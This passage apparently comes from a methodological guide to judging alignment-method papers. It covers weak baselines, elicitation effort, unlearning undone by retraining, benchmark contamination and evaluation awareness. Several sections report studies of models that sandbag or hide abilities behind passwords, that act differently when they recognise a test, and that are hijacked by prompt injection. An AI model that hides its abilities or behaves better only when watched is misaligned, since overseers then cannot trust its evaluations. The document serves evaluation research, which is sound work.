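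AxBench appears to have tested a weak version of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually worry that a new method was compared with a weak version of an older one, but the more fashionable method can just as easily be the weak one.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. On several sets of tags, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. However, the LoRA score came from an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels than in that test, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest may be because the new labels are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Steering could therefore have matched LoRA partly because its test was easier. But the gap between steering and prompting in the concept score nearly closed, which easier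 labels alone wouldn't readily explain.

Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the features that best matched a label. That is a reasonable way to test whether well-labelled features work, but someone who wants to steer a model towards honesty needs a feature for honesty, even if it isn't among the best matches.

Prompting can seem an unfair baseline for methods that edit a model's activations, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is weak when the claim is that a method is useful in practice, because a user who can get the result with a prompt has no need to edit activations. It is stronger when the claim is that a feature represents a concept. A prompt can't test that, and a random feature would be a better control.

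Together, these studies cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' ranking of sparse autoencoders among methods that edit activations, but none of them overturns prompting's lead.

### Probes and placebos

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied probes that use a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. They collected 113 classification data sets and tried ten settings for each of five ordinary methods. They then tested whether adding the new probes to these methods improved results when the method was chosen by validation score. With plenty of balanced data, the new probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 data sets, but average test performance fell slightly.

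Earlier work by Bricken and others had found a small advantage for such probes. The probes in that study used every word of a text by taking each feature's maximum value, and the baseline did the same with raw activations. Taking the maximum works poorly on raw activations, so using the same method for both was not necessarily fair to the baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which words matter. The share of data sets on which the sparse-autoencoder probes won depended heavily on the comparison:

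| What each side could use | Wins for sparse-autoencoder probes |
|---|---|
| Both used only the last token (roughly, the last word) | 2.2% |
| The probes used the whole text, the baseline only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both could use the whole text | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent wins in the second row disappeared once the baseline had the same information. These percentages are based on small counts. They fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 data sets, although the paper mentions 60.

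Kantamneni and colleagues nearly drew the wrong conclusion when they found a sparse-autoencoder feature that picked out mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar data set. They later discovered that ordinary logistic regression could do it too. They acknowledge that more work on their sparse-autoencoder probes might have changed the outcome, and ask researchers to put equal effort into the method being tested and its baselines.

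The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) agrees that the choice of baseline mattered in this study. But it warns against attributing every disagreement with more positive studies to the baseline, because those studies also used different features and classifiers. It recommends a matched study that fixes the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget.

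*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with a baseline similar to a placebo, in which some parts were frozen at random values or held near them during training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's knowledge.

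A sparse autoencoder scored 0.90 for interpretability, but a partly random one scored 0.87. The rest of the partly random network was trained normally, though, and in one version the "random" directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees. The results therefore show only that these scores can't measure how much sparse autoencoders have learned, not that they learn nothing.

### Whether assessors can agree on what is strong

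All this assumes that assessors can recognise a strong baseline, but Király and colleagues found this difficult. Their three pairs of reviewers had kappas of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.67 for agreement on whether a paper included a state-of-the-art baseline, and the two lower values count as poor. The reviewers never reached a consensus on two papers, and in both they disagreed only about this baseline and its possible substitutes. Some reviewers accepted a widely used competitor even if the paper didn't justify it, while others were stricter.

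The best answer is probably a named list of required baselines for each kind of claim. An assessor would then only have to check whether a particular comparison is there, without deciding what the state of the art is. A starting list might look like this:

| Claim | Required baselines |
|---|---|
| A training method reduces a behaviour | Plain system prompt; ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour; the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral text |
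| A detector finds a behaviour | Linear probe; a language model asked directly; word counts; never raising an alarm |
| Steering changes a behaviour | Plain prompt; ordinary fine-tuning; difference in means; a random vector of the same length |

Earlier work has named specific baselines. McGreivy and Hakim named the solvers they considered state of the art for two classes of equation, and 13 of the 25 failures under their second rule were in those classes. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) contains a risk-of-bias tool for methods that decide which model, or part of a model, should handle an input. The tool lists established baselines for each scale of routing and uses fixed rules to calculate a judgement from the answers to its questions. The paper's human authors audited 60 reports and confirmed 93.3% agreement with the tool's judgements.

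That figure is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers all six of the tool's domains rather than baselines alone and isn't corrected for chance. Checking a judgement may also be easier than making one. Király and colleagues' reviewers also had to look for an uninformed guess, which should take much less judgement than identifying the state of the art. Two pairs agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.70, but the third pair's kappa was only 0.14. Kappa can be erratic when nearly all papers get the same answer, as they did here, but the low result still suggests that even a simple item needs clear instructions.

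A list of baselines also can't show whether the evaluators tuned them properly. Builders could satisfy it with one careless prompt. Assessing tuning and resources would still require judgement, although stated budgets and published code would make it easier. The list would need a date, because a strong baseline may be weak two years later. It should allow exceptions if researchers explain them.

For M, the answer to the first signalling question is clearly no. The builders compared it only with the untuned model, and they present M as a way to reduce deception. "High risk" seems right, since an ordinary prompt could plausibly produce much of an 8-point drop. AxBench shows how effective prompts can be, but it tested whether models would mention a concept, not whether they would stop deceiving, so a prompt might do little here. If testing confirmed that, the rating should improve, although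 the comparisons with ordinary and placebo fine-tuning would still be missing. Testing a prompt would need no training, only 200 more responses from the original model and a wording that the evaluators had chosen using other prompts.

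## Checking how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the behaviour

Method M's builders appear to have taken one response per model on each of their 200 prompts. A model that answers honestly once may deceive on another attempt or if the wording changes. With more elicitation effort, they might have found a deception rate well above 12%.

Weak elicitation is less of a problem in ordinary machine learning. A team that claims its model can prove theorems will look for the prompts and settings that produce the most proofs, and one correct proof shows that the model can produce it. Many alignment claims are that a model no longer does something, such as lie, which no number of honest answers can prove. A team that searches less will find fewer failures and report a better result, so teams that test their own methods have little reason to search harder.

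### Looking for failures and looking for ability

Evaluators of an alignment method usually need to elicit both the behaviour that the method should remove and the useful abilities that it should leave alone. If they put too little effort into eliciting the unwanted behaviour, the method looks more effective than it is. Too little effort on the abilities usually makes it look more damaging than it is, because a model that could have answered with a clearer prompt or more time gets a low score.

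Tests often understate ability in this way. In *Agents are under-elicited*, simple changes to the prompts and the surrounding software roughly doubled the scores of AI agents on optimisation tasks, whatever the budget. The blogger joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent on PaperBench, which tests the ability to replicate research papers, but had four times as long. If M's evaluators gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that suited only the original, M would seem to have reduced the model's ability more than it did.

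However, a crude test of ability can favour the method by hiding damage, for instance if it is so hard that both models score near zero. An assessor should be most suspicious when evaluators search at length for prompts that show the model is still useful, but make only a single pass through a fixed list of questions to show that it is safe, because both choices favour the method.

### What a short test misses

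If a model misbehaves with probability p on each sample, and the samples are independent, then:

chance of seeing no failures in n samples = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a method cuts a behaviour from 5% of responses to 0.5%. A test with 100 samples would find no failures 61% of the time, and the paper could then report that the behaviour had disappeared, even though a service that gives a million responses would still produce about 5,000 failures. A test with 1,000 samples would find no failures less than 1% of the time.

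If n samples contain no failures, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A clean test of 100 samples is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean samples. The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, so thousands of polite questions would reveal little about how the model behaves under pressure.

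Repeated attempts also change comparisons between two models. The table assumes that every attempt is independent and that M's rates of 20% and 12% apply equally to every prompt. It gives the chance of at least one deceptive response:

| Attempts per prompt | Baseline | Method M | Drop in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 8 | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% | 17 | 19% |
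| 20 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 7% |

M's relative reduction shrinks from 40% to 19% over ten attempts, although neither model has changed. The drop in percentage points first grows and then shrinks, so builders could choose five attempts to report a large drop, or one attempt to report a large relative reduction. The top row is the relevant one when a user asks a question only once, but M is much less effective when the user can keep asking until the model shows the behaviour.

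Real attempts are rarely independent. If M's 24 bad prompts always led to deception and the other 176 never did, the rate would stay at 12% however often the evaluators asked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic that fall between this extreme and full independence. Attempts to hijack a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. In this case the formula is fairly accurate for the first few attempts but not beyond that, so evaluators need to measure the effect of repetition instead of calculating it.

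### Unlearning that came undone

Some of the best evidence on elicitation effort comes from machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or hazardous biology, from a model. Unlearning is a good test case because evaluators can use an answer key to check whether the knowledge has come back.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model and tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. They used five techniques that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model, including light retraining. The table gives accuracy on four-option biology questions, where guessing would score 0.25, for the original model and four of the methods. The last column gives a 0-to-1 score for the quality of longer answers.

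| Model | Before any search | Best result from prompts | Best result from changing the model | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

After five kinds of prompt search, the model still did little better than guessing. An evaluator who could only write prompts would therefore conclude that RR had worked, while one who could retrain the model would find most of the knowledge easy to recover. Retraining with at most 16 steps and 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model generally useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

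TAR resisted, but the model could barely write fluently afterwards. Its score on a general multiple-choice exam fell only from 0.64 to 0.54, so a team using only that exam to check ability would have missed most of the damage. This is the exception mentioned earlier, where a crude test of ability favours the method.

Retraining seems to give a cautious estimate of what a determined user might find with prompts, so it is a relevant test even for a model that the public can reach only through a chat window. Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt techniques in 64 of 65 models. It also recovered at least as much as a further technique that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private in 60 of the models. All 65 models, however, came from the same original.

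Retraining may also teach a model the knowledge afresh, so an assessor should look for a control that never had it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) included such a control and retrained its models on 1% of the full data set, a tenth of the material to be forgotten. The control still couldn't reproduce the answers, so any rebound in the other models was probably recovery of old knowledge. One unlearning method, combined with the paper's new way of updating the weights, stayed close to the control throughout. This shows that unlearning doesn't always fail, at least with that much retraining. However, the paper appears to have retrained the new and old versions with different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights), in which case the effort may not have been equal.

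Comparison with untrained networks can change how an assessor interprets fast relearning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, suppressed some of its rules, and measured how long the rules took to return. Untrained networks learned the lowest level of rules within very few steps, faster than the fine-tuned networks relearned it. A quick return of those rules would therefore not be evidence that they had survived.

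The choice of retraining data also affects whether unlearning appears to have worked. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the forgotten information came back after retraining on examples in the same format about different people, but not after retraining on examples about the same people in a different format. Researchers had concluded from an earlier benchmark that topic mattered most, so an evaluator acting in good faith might have chosen examples by topic and declared the unlearning a success.

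Knowledge may return so easily because the model still processes it but has learned not to express it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activations before and after unlearning and found that they hardly differed in the first two thirds of the layers. Most of the change came near the output. Recovery isn't always complete, though. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models improved a lot but stayed below the original, and the gap was larger when the researchers had removed 30% to 50% of the knowledge.

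### More effort without retraining

Evaluators without access to a model's weights can still try harder to elicit a behaviour by changing their prompts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered between 30.7% and 54.4% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, on average across six unlearning methods, just by emphasising key words in the prompt.

They can also ask more than once. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, note that most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives essentially one answer per question. They instead drew 200 random answers to each question and estimated the expected score of the most revealing one out of k:

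leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score for one answer, 1 if it reveals the fact the model was meant to forget and 0 if it doesn't. The questions were about invented authors, so a model that had never seen the data could only guess.

| Model | Best of 1 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
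| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |

NPO's 0.745 is less of a failure than it looks, because a model that never saw the facts reached 0.622 after the same number of guesses. Measured against that control, NPO closed about 69% of the gap between knowing and not knowing when judged on one answer, and about 53% when judged on 128. More effort made NPO look worse, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. An assessor should therefore check that the evaluators gave the control as many attempts as the method.

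Increasing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO with one attempt, but more with 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings mostly stayed the same as they varied the number of attempts, so reversals may be uncommon. The number of attempts can't be interpreted without the sampling settings. At a setting that allowed very little randomness, leakage hardly rose with more attempts, because the model kept giving nearly the same answer.

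### Bringing out hidden abilities

Researchers have also tested elicitation on models they trained to hide an ability, as the red team did in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. Fine-tuning, often the most trusted technique for this, doesn't always work best. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), five worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of a password-locked model to 58%, while full fine-tuning averaged only 28%. On a version of the same model that hid its ability differently, the worked examples reached 27% and fine-tuning 58%. An evaluator who relied on either technique alone would have badly underestimated one of the models. Fine-tuning results for the password-locked model also had a spread of about 17 points over five trials, so a single unlucky run could have suggested that the model had almost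 no hidden ability.

The evaluators' skill with a technique can also change the verdict. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) reported that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out models' hidden abilities, but that steering the activations failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tried steering again with a more carefully chosen intervention. This version matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions across 11 password-locked models, and it also worked for programming on three code-specialised models. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to how the team had steered the models.

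These experiments may understate how hard elicitation will be in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to elicit abilities from password-locked models than from models that hide them because of goals that emerged in training.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran stronger tests on twelve published defences against misuse. Most of the originally reported failure rates were near zero, but most of the defences failed over 90% of the time in the new tests. In June 2026, however, Narisetty and colleagues found that another defence remained effective, cutting the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and to 2.6% for an attack written with the defence in mind. They used only one weak model and one attack template.

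### What an assessor should ask

Several organisations have published guidance on elicitation. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute follow *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in which they establish a baseline, run a pilot study, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and record both failed and successful attempts. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

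The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, includes guidelines that a small, experienced team could hopefully follow within a month. Evaluators correct failures that are easy to fix, such as a fault in the software around the model, before they count a task as beyond the model's ability. METR acknowledges that this can overestimate ability if evaluators excuse too many failures, and underestimate it if they excuse too few.

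Most of this guidance is about what models can do. Government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most alignment claims rest on those tests. The document's general advice still applies: evaluators should log every change to their prompts, report how many attempts and how much reasoning they allowed, and never refine prompts on the items they use for the final result.

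As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of items to refine prompts and 20% to 30% for the final test. That would leave 40 to 60 of M's 200 prompts for the final test. With 50 prompts and independent responses, the standard error would be about 7 points, nearly as large as M's effect. M's evaluators would do better to write new prompts for the search and keep all 200 for the result.

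The signalling questions below cover both kinds of effort:

| Subject | Signalling question | Low-risk answer | High-risk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Does the paper state the attempts per prompt, sampling settings, staff time and compute? | Ten samples per prompt and two weeks' work by two people | One greedy answer per prompt, for a claim that the behaviour is gone |
| Expertise | Had the testers used these techniques successfully before, or shown that they work on a model known to have the behaviour? | They first recovered a planted behaviour from a practice model | They tried a technique once, with default settings, and it found nothing |
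| Access | Could they use every kind of access that the claim covers? | They retrained an open-weight model and included a control | They used only prompts, although anyone can download and retrain the model |
| Stopping rule | Did they decide in advance when to stop? | They stopped at a fixed budget, or after a set number of techniques had found nothing new | They stopped when the result looked good |
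| Equal effort | Did the method and the baseline get the same search? | The same techniques and attempts, adapted to each model | Months of work on prompts for the baseline's failures, reused unchanged on the method |

The last row needs some care because prompts that reliably make the baseline deceive may not work on the fine-tuned model. Equal effort means searching for each model's weaknesses separately, then testing both models on fresh prompts of the kinds found in each search.

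Evaluators can also try too hard to elicit the behaviour. If they train M's model on examples of lying, it will lie, as almost any model would. Retraining it on unrelated text would be a fairer test of whether M's effect lasts, as long as the baseline is retrained in the same way. Instructing a model to play a dishonest character has a similar problem, because the model is then following instructions and may not be deceiving anyone. A result that shows no deception may also mean that the model recognised the test, and repeating the test would not fix that.

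For M, the answers on budget, expertise and the stopping rule are all "no information", and sampling one response per prompt is little effort. "Some concerns" seems right, because the paper claims only that M reduces deception, and both models appear to have been tested in the same way. A claim that M eliminates a behaviour, based on 200 clean responses, should be rated high risk. Sampling ten responses per prompt from each model would take 3,600 more responses and no training, and would show how much of the 40% relative reduction remains.

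### How much effort is enough

A critic can dismiss any clean result by insisting that the evaluators should have tried harder, and nobody can prove the critic wrong. The objection is a serious one, since Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out hidden abilities in models long after their release. But if the tool required proof that no further effort would succeed, it would rate every paper as high risk, and the domain would fail the discrimination test.

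A better rule is to require papers to report their elicitation budget and limit their claims to it. M's paper might say that "with ten attempts per prompt, and two weeks of searching by two experienced testers who could retrain the model, the rate of deception fell from 89% to 72%". A careful evaluator could establish that without bias. Whether someone with a year and a large computing cluster would find more is a question of applicability. If the paper instead claims without qualification that a behaviour is gone, the assessor should hold that claim to a much higher standard.

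Evaluators should fix the budget before they see any results, because otherwise they could stop at whatever point suits the method. They could record the budget using the protocol for preregistering AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues).

Builders might exploit the rule by stating a tiny budget and making a correspondingly tiny claim. The applicability judgement should catch this, and a minimum budget for each kind of claim would also help, just as a list of required baselines would. The AI Security Institute already relates effort to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of the people who might misuse a model. For a model available only through a chat window, the minimum might be several prompting techniques with ten attempts each. For one that anybody can download, it should include light retraining. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps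 for that, so the effort involved is a weak reason for leaving it out.

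## Checking for contamination and for models that recognise the test

If method M's fine-tuning data had included the 200 test prompts, drawing more samples wouldn't help much. The model would keep giving the honest answers it was trained to give on those prompts, and might still deceive on others. A new prompt can also give a misleading result if it looks so much like a test that the model behaves better than it would with a real user.

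### How test items reach a model

Many test items reach models through public text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources, including copied benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items, and instruction-tuning sets with similar questions. Developers sometimes also add test items to training data on purpose. Restricting access to a benchmark gives limited protection. As *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, the benchmark's contents can still spread when developers merge data sets or train one model on another's outputs.

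Post-training data matter most when checking alignment methods for contamination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that searches for shared eight-word sequences found overlap between UltraFeedback, a post-training data set, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They also found overlap between safety evaluations and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People sometimes paste test questions into chatbots, and the logs can later become training data.

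A language model that has seen a benchmark can write training examples that resemble it. M's builders might ask such a model for thousands of situations that tempt a model to be dishonest, paired with honest answers, and unknowingly get close copies of the test prompts. Deleting exact copies wouldn't solve this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer.

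The direction of the bias depends on the response paired with the leaked prompt. In chat logs, a request for help with a crime might be followed by a refusal or by the requested help. But M's builders would have put honest responses in M's fine-tuning data, so any overlap between that data and the test should favour M.

### Why shared contamination partly cancels

M and its baseline started from the same model, so they share its pretraining data. If those data made both models 5 points less deceptive on the test prompts than on new ones, the difference between them would still be 8 points. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) rely on this reasoning in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They couldn't inspect the pretraining data of their Qwen models, but any earlier exposure would have affected the clean and contaminated versions alike.

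Shared contamination often doesn't cancel out completely. Suppose both models learned honest answers to 60 of the 200 prompts during pretraining and never deceive on them. If M reduces deception by 8 points on the other 140, the test will show a drop of only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points, which would understate M's benefit. Shared contamination could also exaggerate the benefit if fine-tuning made M more likely to repeat what it had memorised.

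Overlap between M's own training data and the test doesn't cancel, because the baseline never saw those data. Suppose 30% of the test prompts overlap with M's fine-tuning data, and M deceives on only 2% of them. Its rate on the remaining prompts is:

rate on new prompts = (overall rate − share overlapping × rate on overlap) ÷ (1 − share overlapping)

= (12% − 0.3 × 2%) ÷ 0.7 = 16.3%

If the baseline deceives on 20% of both groups, M's true gain is 3.7 points, not 8. An overlap of about 44% would explain the whole drop. The assessor should check the baseline's rate on each group, because the overlapping prompts might be easier.

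Deleting the overlapping prompts may not be enough. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data, though for one model, part of this gap arose because the clean version got worse. On a set of logic puzzles, however, training on most kinds of reworded problems barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

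A gain on the unseen half is arguably a problem of applicability rather than bias, because the model does perform better on new items from the same source. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a control benchmark from the same field. If M improved on its own test but not on the control, readers shouldn't expect it to reduce deception more generally.

### How much contamination studies have found

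Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem, even if the wording differed. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. One data set also contained at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. These discoveries were possible because Olmo's data is public, so it would be unfair to assume that closed models are less contaminated.

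*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training). The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and checked whether it produced other test items that weren't in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. But the result shows that contamination doesn't necessarily cancel out when the method and the baseline use different base models.

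For safety tests, a particularly relevant example is *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that detects harmful prompts and attempts to hijack other models. Its developers compared their training data with their benchmarks after training:

| Test set | Overlap with the detector's training data |
|---|---|
| Russian prompt-injection set | 27.1% |
| Aegis-2.0 | 21.3% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% |
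| S-Eval base-risk set | 0.40% |
| English prompt-injection set | 0.07% |

The developers had already tried to remove overlap with Aegis-2.0, but 176 of that dataset's 1,964 test prompts still had substantial word-for-word matches. The low figure for the English set is misleading because the set contains the same items as the Russian set in translation, and the search compared texts only within one language. All this overlap was with the detector's own training data, so a detector trained on other data wouldn't have the same advantage.

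Overlap between training and test data doesn't always change scores much. *IronLLM* (2026) searched for both shared wording and shared meaning, and found that decontamination changed scores only slightly on most benchmarks. An assessor who finds overlap should therefore ask for separate results on the overlapping and clean items before deciding how serious the overlap is.

### The checks and their limits

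| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Search the training data for word sequences from the test | Paraphrases and translations |
| Paraphrase search | Find training examples with a similar meaning, then have a person or model compare them | Examples that the search ranks too low or the judge misreads |
| Canary string | Put a unique marker in the test files, then search for it or ask the model to reproduce it | Copies without the marker |
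| Recitation | Ask the model to continue or complete test items | Items that affected the model but that it can't recite |
| Tests written after the training cut-off | Use items that didn't exist when the developers collected the data | New items that closely resemble old ones |
| Old items against new | Compare the method's effect on both | Small biases, unless there are many items |

Text overlap is the usual check, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that no single standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had identified. All the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. A looser rule can remove too much. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers abandoned a rule based on four-character sequences because it removed 92% to 96% of candidate training examples.

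Paraphrase search works better but makes mistakes too. The judge model that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training example covered part of the problem, according to their own labels. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. Searching an enormous pretraining corpus this way takes a lot of compute, but M's builders would only need to search their own fine-tuning data.

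Comparing old items with new ones doesn't require the training data at all. The assessor needs the effect on each set:

bias from contamination = effect on old items − effect on new items

In the example with 30% overlap, this is 8 − 3.7 = 4.3 points. Comparing the effects is better than comparing M's own scores, because the new prompts may be harder for both models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* illustrates this with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the changed tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower, but Kimi's lead shrank only from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

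With 200 old and 200 new prompts, a difference of 4.3 points could easily be chance. If the new prompts are clearly free of overlap, evaluators should use them for the main result. Tuning on the old items could also cause a gap, as it could with the competition problems that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark with both contamination and faulty tests. Its 500 tasks come from public software repositories, which model developers also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number.

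GPT-5 had seen the solutions, so it could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used another judge model to check for this in the strongest cases. But it published examples rather than a count of contaminated tasks, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults, which means that at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the task description. A model that had seen the original fix could know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that described the missing detail.

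Alignment tests could have the same weakness. If M's builders used the test's judge model to choose training examples, M could learn what that judge overlooks without seeing any test prompts. Searching for copied prompts would not detect this, so an assessor should also ask whether the builders used the scoring rules or the judge at any point in training.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after pass rates on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may explain much of the rise, but replacement benchmarks evidently also need checking.

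### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that technical terms, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal conversations can all reveal a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario. A convincing company name may therefore help less than a task that someone would give to an AI.

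Researchers can look for awareness in what a model writes, in its internal activations, or in how its behaviour changes when a prompt looks less like a test. These measures often give different results. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations in six open-weight models. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19.

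The probes may have partly detected the style of the prompts, since benchmark questions and real chats differ in many ways. But the absence of any mention of testing isn't good evidence that a model is unaware of it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a coding model to use a Python feature more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning, the model still used the feature more often on test-like prompts than on deployment-like ones, by 7 points. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points.

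The simplest way to manipulate evaluation awareness is to tell the model whether it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the trained behaviour. Telling it that it was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

Researchers can also steer a model's activations to make it less aware of being tested. A speaker from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced the model's mentions of testing and increased its misaligned behaviour. One would expect this if awareness had been making the model look safer, but the speaker cautioned that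 questions about causation remained.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to establish whether awareness of being tested causes a model to refuse requests. The researchers held selected neurons at their normal average values, which cut the rate at which models voiced this awareness from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, but the drop in voiced awareness explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall arose because the same neurons contributed directly to refusal, and unspoken awareness could account for at most 39% to 47%. Attributing the whole fall to awareness would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect.

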